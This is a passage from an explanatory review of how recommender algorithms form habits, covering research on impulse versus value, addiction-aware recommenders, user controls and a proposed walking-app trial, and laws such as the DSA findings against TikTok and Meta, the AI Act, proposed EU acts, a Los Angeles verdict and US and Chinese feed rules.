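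Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. That assumption fits a viewer who wishes she were asleep, but a company that assumed all long sessions were impulsive could misjudge a nurse unwinding after a late shift. The model also doesn't account for earlier sessions, so it describes how someone stays too long in one visit but not how visiting becomes a habit.

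### What return visits can reveal

Four researchers at Meta tried to separate impulse from value without surveys. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that an impulsive visit makes another visit more likely for only a short time, while a worthwhile one has a longer effect. The expected rate of visits is a base rate plus, for each past visit,

impulse × β₁ × e^(−β₁t) + value × β₂ × e^(−β₂t),

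where t is the time since that visit and β₁ is larger than β₂. In the main simulations, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1. After one unit of time, the impulse effect had therefore fallen to 2% of its starting level and the value effect to 37%. By comparing what people saw with when they came back, the algorithm estimates which content appeals to impulse and which has value to them. It then recommends only for value.

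Agarwal and colleagues proved that both impulse and value can be identified from enough data if the model is right. In their simulation, recommending for estimated value achieved the highest possible score. Recommending for impulse and value together scored little more than half as high, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle. One of the experiments used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from a single simulated person. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. Fewer visits gave less accurate estimates, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar people. The proof also requires that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is hard to arrange in a feed that learns from every visit.

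Habits cause a deeper problem because the method identifies value by how long its effect lasts, and habits last too. It can't separate impulse from value if their effects fade at the same rate. A man who opens an app on every train journey out of habit will keep returning for months, and the algorithm could easily count this as evidence that he values what he finds there. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, and they acknowledge that people may keep returning to a platform that isn't serving their goals. Return visits may therefore be a better signal than clicks for telling clickbait from worthwhile articles, but they are a poor test of whether someone wants the habit of visiting.

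### Discouraging long sessions

Some researchers try to limit overuse directly. Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, first simulated how it might arise. Their simulated people choose between actions using

score = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value,

where the planned value comes from thinking ahead and the habitual value from past rewards. (This β is unrelated to the earlier ones.) The recommender tries four kinds of content and learns which one people accept. Across 900 simulations for each setting, more people avoided overuse when planning had more weight. More of them overused the service when the researchers hid the healthy alternative from them.

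Bolis and colleagues call their work addiction-aware, but they test no remedy in this study. They also count anyone who fails to find the best long-term strategy as addicted, a much broader definition than a psychiatrist would use.

Several of the same researchers tested a remedy in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026). Their recommender has two modules. One gains a point when the person accepts a recommendation and loses one when the person rejects it. The other gains a point when the person stays away from the content and loses one when use is prolonged. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user, classified behaviour in blocks of 200 steps, and compared the results with those of a recommender in which both modules maximised engagement.

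With that comparison system, people for whom most content was addictive mainly ended up overusing the platform, and those for whom most content wasn't addictive gradually left. Few in either group settled into moderate use. The opposing modules produced more moderate use at first, but over time many people left the platform entirely. Slowing the engagement module's learning helped, as did letting both modules learn from every interaction (the "paired" version). Livella and colleagues report that the paired version substantially reduced addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement, and that it still worked with 16 kinds of content instead of four. They give no effect sizes in the published abstract, so it is hard to say how much engagement a company would keep.

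In the simulation, the second module receives a signal when use has become prolonged and harmful. A real platform can record that someone watched for an hour, but not whether they lost sleep or were passing time on a train. Even in the simulation, some addiction-like behaviour persisted under difficult conditions.

Break reminders are a milder version of the same idea, and most platforms now offer them. People usually have to set them up by hand, so Saig and Rosenfeld, in *Learning to Take a Break*, propose an algorithm that learns when to prompt each person. The underlying model, set out in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), assumes that interest declines with extended use, so a well-timed break can increase use in the long run. This gives companies a commercial reason to suggest breaks. But because the algorithm maximises long-term engagement, it would suggest a break only when that was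 likely to increase the person's use over time. An algorithm meant to help someone use the app less would need a different objective.

### Controls that people set themselves

All of these methods require designers to guess which changes a person would accept. Controls let the person decide. Among controls, daily time limits have the best evidence. They cut use by 22 minutes a day in the trial by Allcott and colleagues. Because people chose the limits themselves, designers didn't need a theory of addiction to distinguish the tired viewer from the nurse.

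Without such a tool, people can try to protect themselves by clicking less, as in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much they care about keeping their present views compared with enjoying the content. Someone who stops clicking can still change through friends who keep following the recommendations. The platform earns less when people click less, so it has little reason to help them cut back.

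Controls could also let people describe the change they want. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) lets people control recommenders with requests in ordinary language. A viewer might ask for no cliffhangers after half past ten. Her request also gives the company information that clicks don't. If she writes it at noon and watches a cliffhanger at midnight, the company knows that she had a plan and didn't follow it. She still needs to be able to revise the request, since the plan may have been the mistake, not the viewing.

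An exit may need to undo what the system has already done. On X, for example, people who turn off the algorithmic feed seem to keep following the accounts it led them to. A better exit would list those accounts and offer to unfollow them. It would also let people delete their viewing history from a period they regret, so that the recommender doesn't bring the old habit back.

The case for showing people the reason for each suggestion is mostly ethical, since they can't object to a target they don't know about. Showing reasons might also make suggestions more or less effective, which a micro-randomised trial could measure by randomising whether each suggestion includes its reason.

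Fading prompts out addresses a different weakness, since the prompt itself can become the cue for the habit. The evidence for fading is indirect. Most of the savings from Opower's letters continued after the company stopped sending them, but it stopped all at once, so the trial doesn't show whether reducing the letters gradually would have preserved more of the savings.

### An activity app with these safeguards

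Suppose a woman installs an app because she wants to walk for ten minutes after lunch. She sets this target herself, and every four weeks the app asks whether she wants to keep, change or drop it. The app gives a reason for each suggestion, such as "You asked for a reminder after lunch, and it's dry until two." One button pauses the suggestions and another ends the target. If she ends it, the app doesn't try other ways to get her back to it.

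The algorithm chooses which days to suggest a walk and how to word the suggestion. It is rewarded when she walks after lunch but not when she opens the app, so the reward doesn't directly encourage a habit of checking the app. If the algorithm were also rewarded each time she met her target, it could raise its score by discouraging her until she lowered the target from ten minutes to five. The designers therefore score each suggestion against the ten-minute target unless she changes it at a review, which the app runs without the algorithm.

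A penalty based on her initial preferences would be a mistake here, because she installed the app to change. The designers can add the change she asked for to the list of safe shifts and watch for other changes. Volunteers who have the app but receive no suggestions make a better baseline than simulated people with random recommendations. If users who receive suggestions sleep less, give up other exercise or check their phones more than those volunteers, the app is changing more than its users agreed to. In a short survey, the designers can ask users whether they are glad of the suggestions they followed.

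Suppose a woman uses an app to help her build a habit of walking after lunch. Each message mentions the end of lunch, so that finishing lunch can become her cue to walk even without the app. On some days, chosen at random, the app sends nothing. If she walks on most of those days too, it sends fewer messages over the next fortnight. If she doesn't, it asks whether her target still suits her before it sends any more.

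To test persistence, researchers then need to withdraw the messages from some people whether or not they seem ready. Volunteers would agree to this beforehand, and the researchers would randomly assign them to four groups.

| Group | Weeks 1 to 16 | Weeks 17 to 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | Suggestions | Suggestions |
| Faded | Suggestions, with fewer each fortnight from week 9 | None |
| Stopped | Suggestions | None |
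| Comparison | Step recording only | Step recording only |

Sixteen weeks is 112 days, longer than the median of 91 that Lally and colleagues found for exercise habits, though their slowest participants would have needed more than twice as long. Suppose that by week 16 the three groups with suggestions each take 300 more steps after lunch than the comparison group. If the stopped group still takes 120 more in week 42, 40% of the gain has lasted. If the faded group takes 210 more, fading helped. The continued group shows how much of any decline would have happened anyway. If its advantage has also dropped to 120, people probably lost interest in the walk, and stopping the messages didn't add to the decline.

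The bedtime reminders that Luo and colleagues studied show why the withdrawal has to include everything the app has learned. If this app also ranked walking routes on its home screen using data from the first 16 weeks, those rankings might keep people walking after the withdrawal. All four groups should therefore see the same fixed home screen from week 17.

The trial would have to be large. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16/g² people, where g is the effect size in standard deviations. Zeng and colleagues found an average effect of 0.14 at the end of digital activity programmes, which would require about 800 people per group to detect. A lasting effect half that size would require about 3,300 per group. Counting only the steps after lunch should reduce these numbers, because the app targets that hour and the rest of the day mostly adds noise.

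The researchers would also ask people how automatic the walk felt and, in week 42, whether they still wanted it. If many keep walking but wish they had their lunch hour free, the app has built a lasting habit that its users don't accept, and the monthly reviews have failed.

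## What do regulators and courts require?

Most rules for online services concern unlawful content or personal data. A feed can comply with those rules and still get someone into the habit of watching videos until 2 am. A few laws now address that effect, but they refer to addiction, compulsive or excessive use, or harm rather than to habit as psychologists define it.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

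The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as TikTok and Instagram. Article 34 requires these services to assess the "systemic risks" they pose, including how their recommenders contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

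Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, though it doesn't mention addictive design. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) points to recital 83, part of the law's preamble, which lists interfaces that stimulate "behavioural addictions" as a possible source of such harm.

A company can therefore break the law by failing to examine the risk properly or by choosing weak remedies, even if nobody proves that its feed gave any particular person a habit. This avoids having to establish whether a feed changed people's behaviour or adapted to it, which can't be determined from logs. It also means that the DSA doesn't ban habit-forming design as such.

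Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. The experiment on X suggested that switching to such a feed may not undo the effects of the personalised one.

Article 28 protects minors on all but the smallest platforms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on it in July 2025 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they recommend switching off autoplay, push notifications and "streaks" by default for minors. The guidelines also recommend that platforms give more weight to what children say they want than to what they do.

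### TikTok's addictive design

The Commission enforces Articles 34 and 35 itself. On 6 February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached them through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that constant new videos reward people for scrolling and put them into an "autopilot mode". In the Commission's view, TikTok did not properly assess whether these features could harm people and disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it.

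"Autopilot" fairly describes a habit, but a habit need not be compulsive. Frequent opening and late-night use are also ambiguous, for the same reasons that a count of cigarettes is. This ambiguity would seriously weaken the Commission's case if it had to prove that TikTok caused the behaviour, but TikTok's duty is to assess a risk. Ambiguous signs are therefore a reason for TikTok to investigate, and it can run experiments that no outsider can.

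The Commission also considers TikTok's remedies too weak, because people can easily dismiss the app's time-management tools and parents need time and skill to set up its parental controls. The daily limits that reduced use in the trial by Allcott and colleagues were harder to dismiss.

The Commission wants TikTok to gradually disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge them (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*).

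### Facebook and Instagram

On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta, over the same four features on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and overlooked how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. Teenagers can dismiss even the time-management tools that Meta turns on for them by default, and the Commission doubts that a separate page of tips and mental health links has much effect.

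Here the Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, and a recommender that is less focused on engagement. Users could turn both features back on, so someone who likes autoplay would lose very little. Changing the recommender's objective would affect every user, and the Commission has not specified what should replace engagement.

Meta said the findings didn't accurately reflect what it had done to protect teenagers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission issues preliminary finding* (2026). *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis contestable and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

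### TikTok's "rabbit hole effect"

The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November concerns how TikTok's feed ranks videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, particularly for minors and vulnerable adults.

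Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that EU investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques for varying the feed don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. If so, users can't easily change the overall direction of their feed by rejecting individual videos.

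Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found a gap in TikTok's risk report. TikTok rates the risk from a group of problems, including extended use and repeated exposure, as medium-high before its remedies and medium after them. It bases the lower rating partly on the number of rule-breaking videos it removed. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. A better measure would be how often, and for how long, people still receive harmful sequences.

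Measuring that well requires a comparison group, which raises an ethical problem. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that the company had used about 10% of its users as a control group, withholding from them changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death doesn't show what the changes would have done for him. Still, denying people a safeguard against serious harm when they don't know they are in an experiment is very different from withholding a walking reminder from volunteers.

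The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. That should help a viewer who watches sad videos and wishes she didn't, but few people will update their preferences every time their mood changes.

All three findings are preliminary. The companies can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It is also still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

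### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the philosophical idea of manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
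3. They therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

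The harm condition excludes most of the cases that trouble philosophers, such as the disguised jazz promotion. The feed that moves a viewer's bedtime by twenty minutes at a time is a more plausible target. Recital 29 of the Act says that the harm need not be intended and can accumulate over time, so the company couldn't defend itself by pointing out that each step was trivial.

Under the AI Act, a prosecutor would have to show that the feed used a manipulative technique and impaired the viewer's ability to decide. A recommender that only predicts clicks, and shows her a cliffhanger because she tends to watch them, may not be using a manipulative technique. So the Act leaves a large gap in its coverage of habits that form as a side effect.

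According to the recital, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards and has the patient's explicit consent. The text messages to cardiac patients would probably qualify. The recital also states that ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself if it complies with the law.

### Two European proposals

In autumn 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws that explicitly address addictive design. The term had never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

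Article 9 of the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would bar companies from designing or running social media and video-sharing platforms in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, as Galissaire explains. Examples include endless feeds without meaningful breaks and schemes in which people lose a benefit unless they return regularly. A platform would have to apply these protections to every user unless it has established that the user is over 18. Children of 13 and 14 could use social media only through supervised "mini accounts", with screen time capped at an hour a day, according to Smalley (2026) in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*.

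The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, covers adults too and would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices that predates the attention economy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that Article 17 would require services to let people switch off features that companies design to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably expect to encourage it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could therefore protect a viewer who spends time but no money on a service.

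Neither proposal is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states must first agree. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

Critics disagree about whether an off switch goes too far or not far enough. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, calls addictive design a made-up category. It argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, and that a rule against "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to any engaging book or television programme (ITIF, 2026). The objection to the word "addiction" is fair, but people can use an app more than they want to without having a disorder. An off switch also lets each person decide how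 much use is excessive, so regulators don't have to.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much work to users. She compares it to cookie banners, which companies made hard to get through. The Commission had considered disabling such features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Of the respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in, but people who answer a consultation and already want action are hardly typical consumers. Most people who received the limit-setting tool from Allcott and colleagues used it, but the researchers had put it in front of them. Fewer people would probably use a switch three menus deep.

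There is also a dispute about whether new rules are necessary. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* classes interfaces that use data and behavioural biases to prolong use as a form of hypernudge, and argues that the 2005 directive already prohibits them. If that is right, a specific rule requiring only an off switch might give companies a defence they don't have now. Domínguez de Olazábal asks lawmakers to rule out that defence.

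### The Los Angeles verdict

American law has no equivalent of the DSA, so lawsuits have created much of the pressure on platforms. A test case for many similar claims went to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. She blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled before the trial.

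Her lawyers focused on design because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury therefore had to separate the effect of the feed's design from the effect of the videos and pictures in it, which is hard because an endless feed keeps people up late only if its content interests them.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users adequately, and that these failures were a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%, and $3 million in punitive damages. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

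A "substantial factor" doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one, so the jury could partly accept Meta's argument that the plaintiff's difficulties came from other parts of her life and still find the company liable. The verdict concerns one person's case, so it adds little to what the experiments show about users in general. It matters legally because negligence doesn't require an intention to create a habit. A company can be liable for harm it should have foreseen and didn't take reasonable care to prevent. This standard resembles the view of manipulation as carelessness.

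### State laws on addictive feeds

Some American states regulate feeds directly. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, require platforms to get a parent's consent before giving a minor an "addictive feed", which broadly means one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device. Posts the viewer has explicitly requested, for instance by following an account, generally don't count. Both laws also restrict notifications at night.

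These laws define a feed as "addictive" if it is personalised, whether or not anyone is addicted to it. A personalised feed that a teenager looks at for five minutes a week therefore counts, while a chronological one checked every ten minutes doesn't. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to measure a habit. But it fits the experimental evidence only loosely, since chronological feeds reduced the use of Facebook and Instagram but came nowhere near ending it.

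NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It argued that choosing and ranking posts is a form of expression, like a newspaper editor's choice of articles. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand while the case continued, but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from minors by default.

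Whether the law protects a recommender's ranking as expression depends partly on how it chooses posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to present, under its own standards, as protected expression. But it left open whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to how people behave online. Demoting posts that a platform's owner considers hateful resembles an editor's work. A feed that shows whatever someone is most likely to click has a weaker claim to protection, and it is also the kind most likely to build habits that nobody chose.

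### China's rule on inducing addiction

Article 8 of China's Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations, in force since March 2022, requires companies to review their algorithms regularly and forbids models that induce users to become addicted or to spend excessively. The ban applies to users of all ages and covers shopping and news as well as video. Article 18 separately forbids companies from inducing internet addiction in minors.

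The provisions don't define addiction or excessive spending, so the officials who enforce them largely decide what counts as either. The maximum fine for breaching Article 8 is only 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), but the authorities can also order a company to correct its service or suspend updates to it.

Under Article 17, people can turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, or turn off algorithmic recommendations altogether. This option is similar to the non-profiled feed under the DSA, but it also covers smaller services. People can also delete the labels a company uses to target them. However, the provisions still allow steering, and Article 6 requires companies to promote "mainstream values", a goal the state sets without giving the person being steered a say.

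### How the rules would treat a helpful app

Suppose the app that helps a woman walk after lunch operates in all of these places. The table compares it with a large video platform whose feed prolongs late-night viewing.

| Rule | What it mainly turns on | Walking app | Late-night feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Platform size and risk | Not covered, as it publishes no users' posts | Must assess and reduce the risk |
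| AI Act, Article 5 | Technique, effect and significant harm | Allowed unless it manipulates and harms her | Banned only if all the conditions hold |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Design or foreseeable effect | Needs an off switch if compulsive use is foreseeable | Needs an off switch |
| KIDS Act, Article 9 (proposed) | Age, and intended or likely effect | Not covered | Banned for minors if it encourages excessive use |
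| California negligence law | Carelessness and injury | Liable if careless goals injure her | Liable if careless design harms a user |
| California feed law | Age and design | Not covered, as the suggestions are its own | Needs a parent's consent for minors |
| China's Article 8 | Inducing addiction or overspending | Allowed | Banned if it induces addiction |

These requirements pose little risk to the walking app, mainly because walking after lunch rarely hurts anyone. Language apps are a harder case. Domínguez de Olazábal lists engagement streaks among the features recognised in Article 17 as possibly encouraging compulsive use, but streaks are also a common way to keep learners practising every day. An off switch suits this case well because learners who want the streak can keep it, while those who do a lesson at midnight only to avoid losing it can turn it off.

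The Digital Fairness Act would also ban some kinds of nagging, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The ban could apply even to an app designed to help its users. If the woman ends her walking target, for example, the app might not be allowed to keep asking her to restart it.

Hardly any of these rules depend on whether the user or the app's owner chose the goal, although that matters a great deal to whether steering is acceptable. The AI Act's exception for medical treatment with explicit consent comes closest to making that distinction. Otherwise, much the same tests of harm, design and age apply in both cases.
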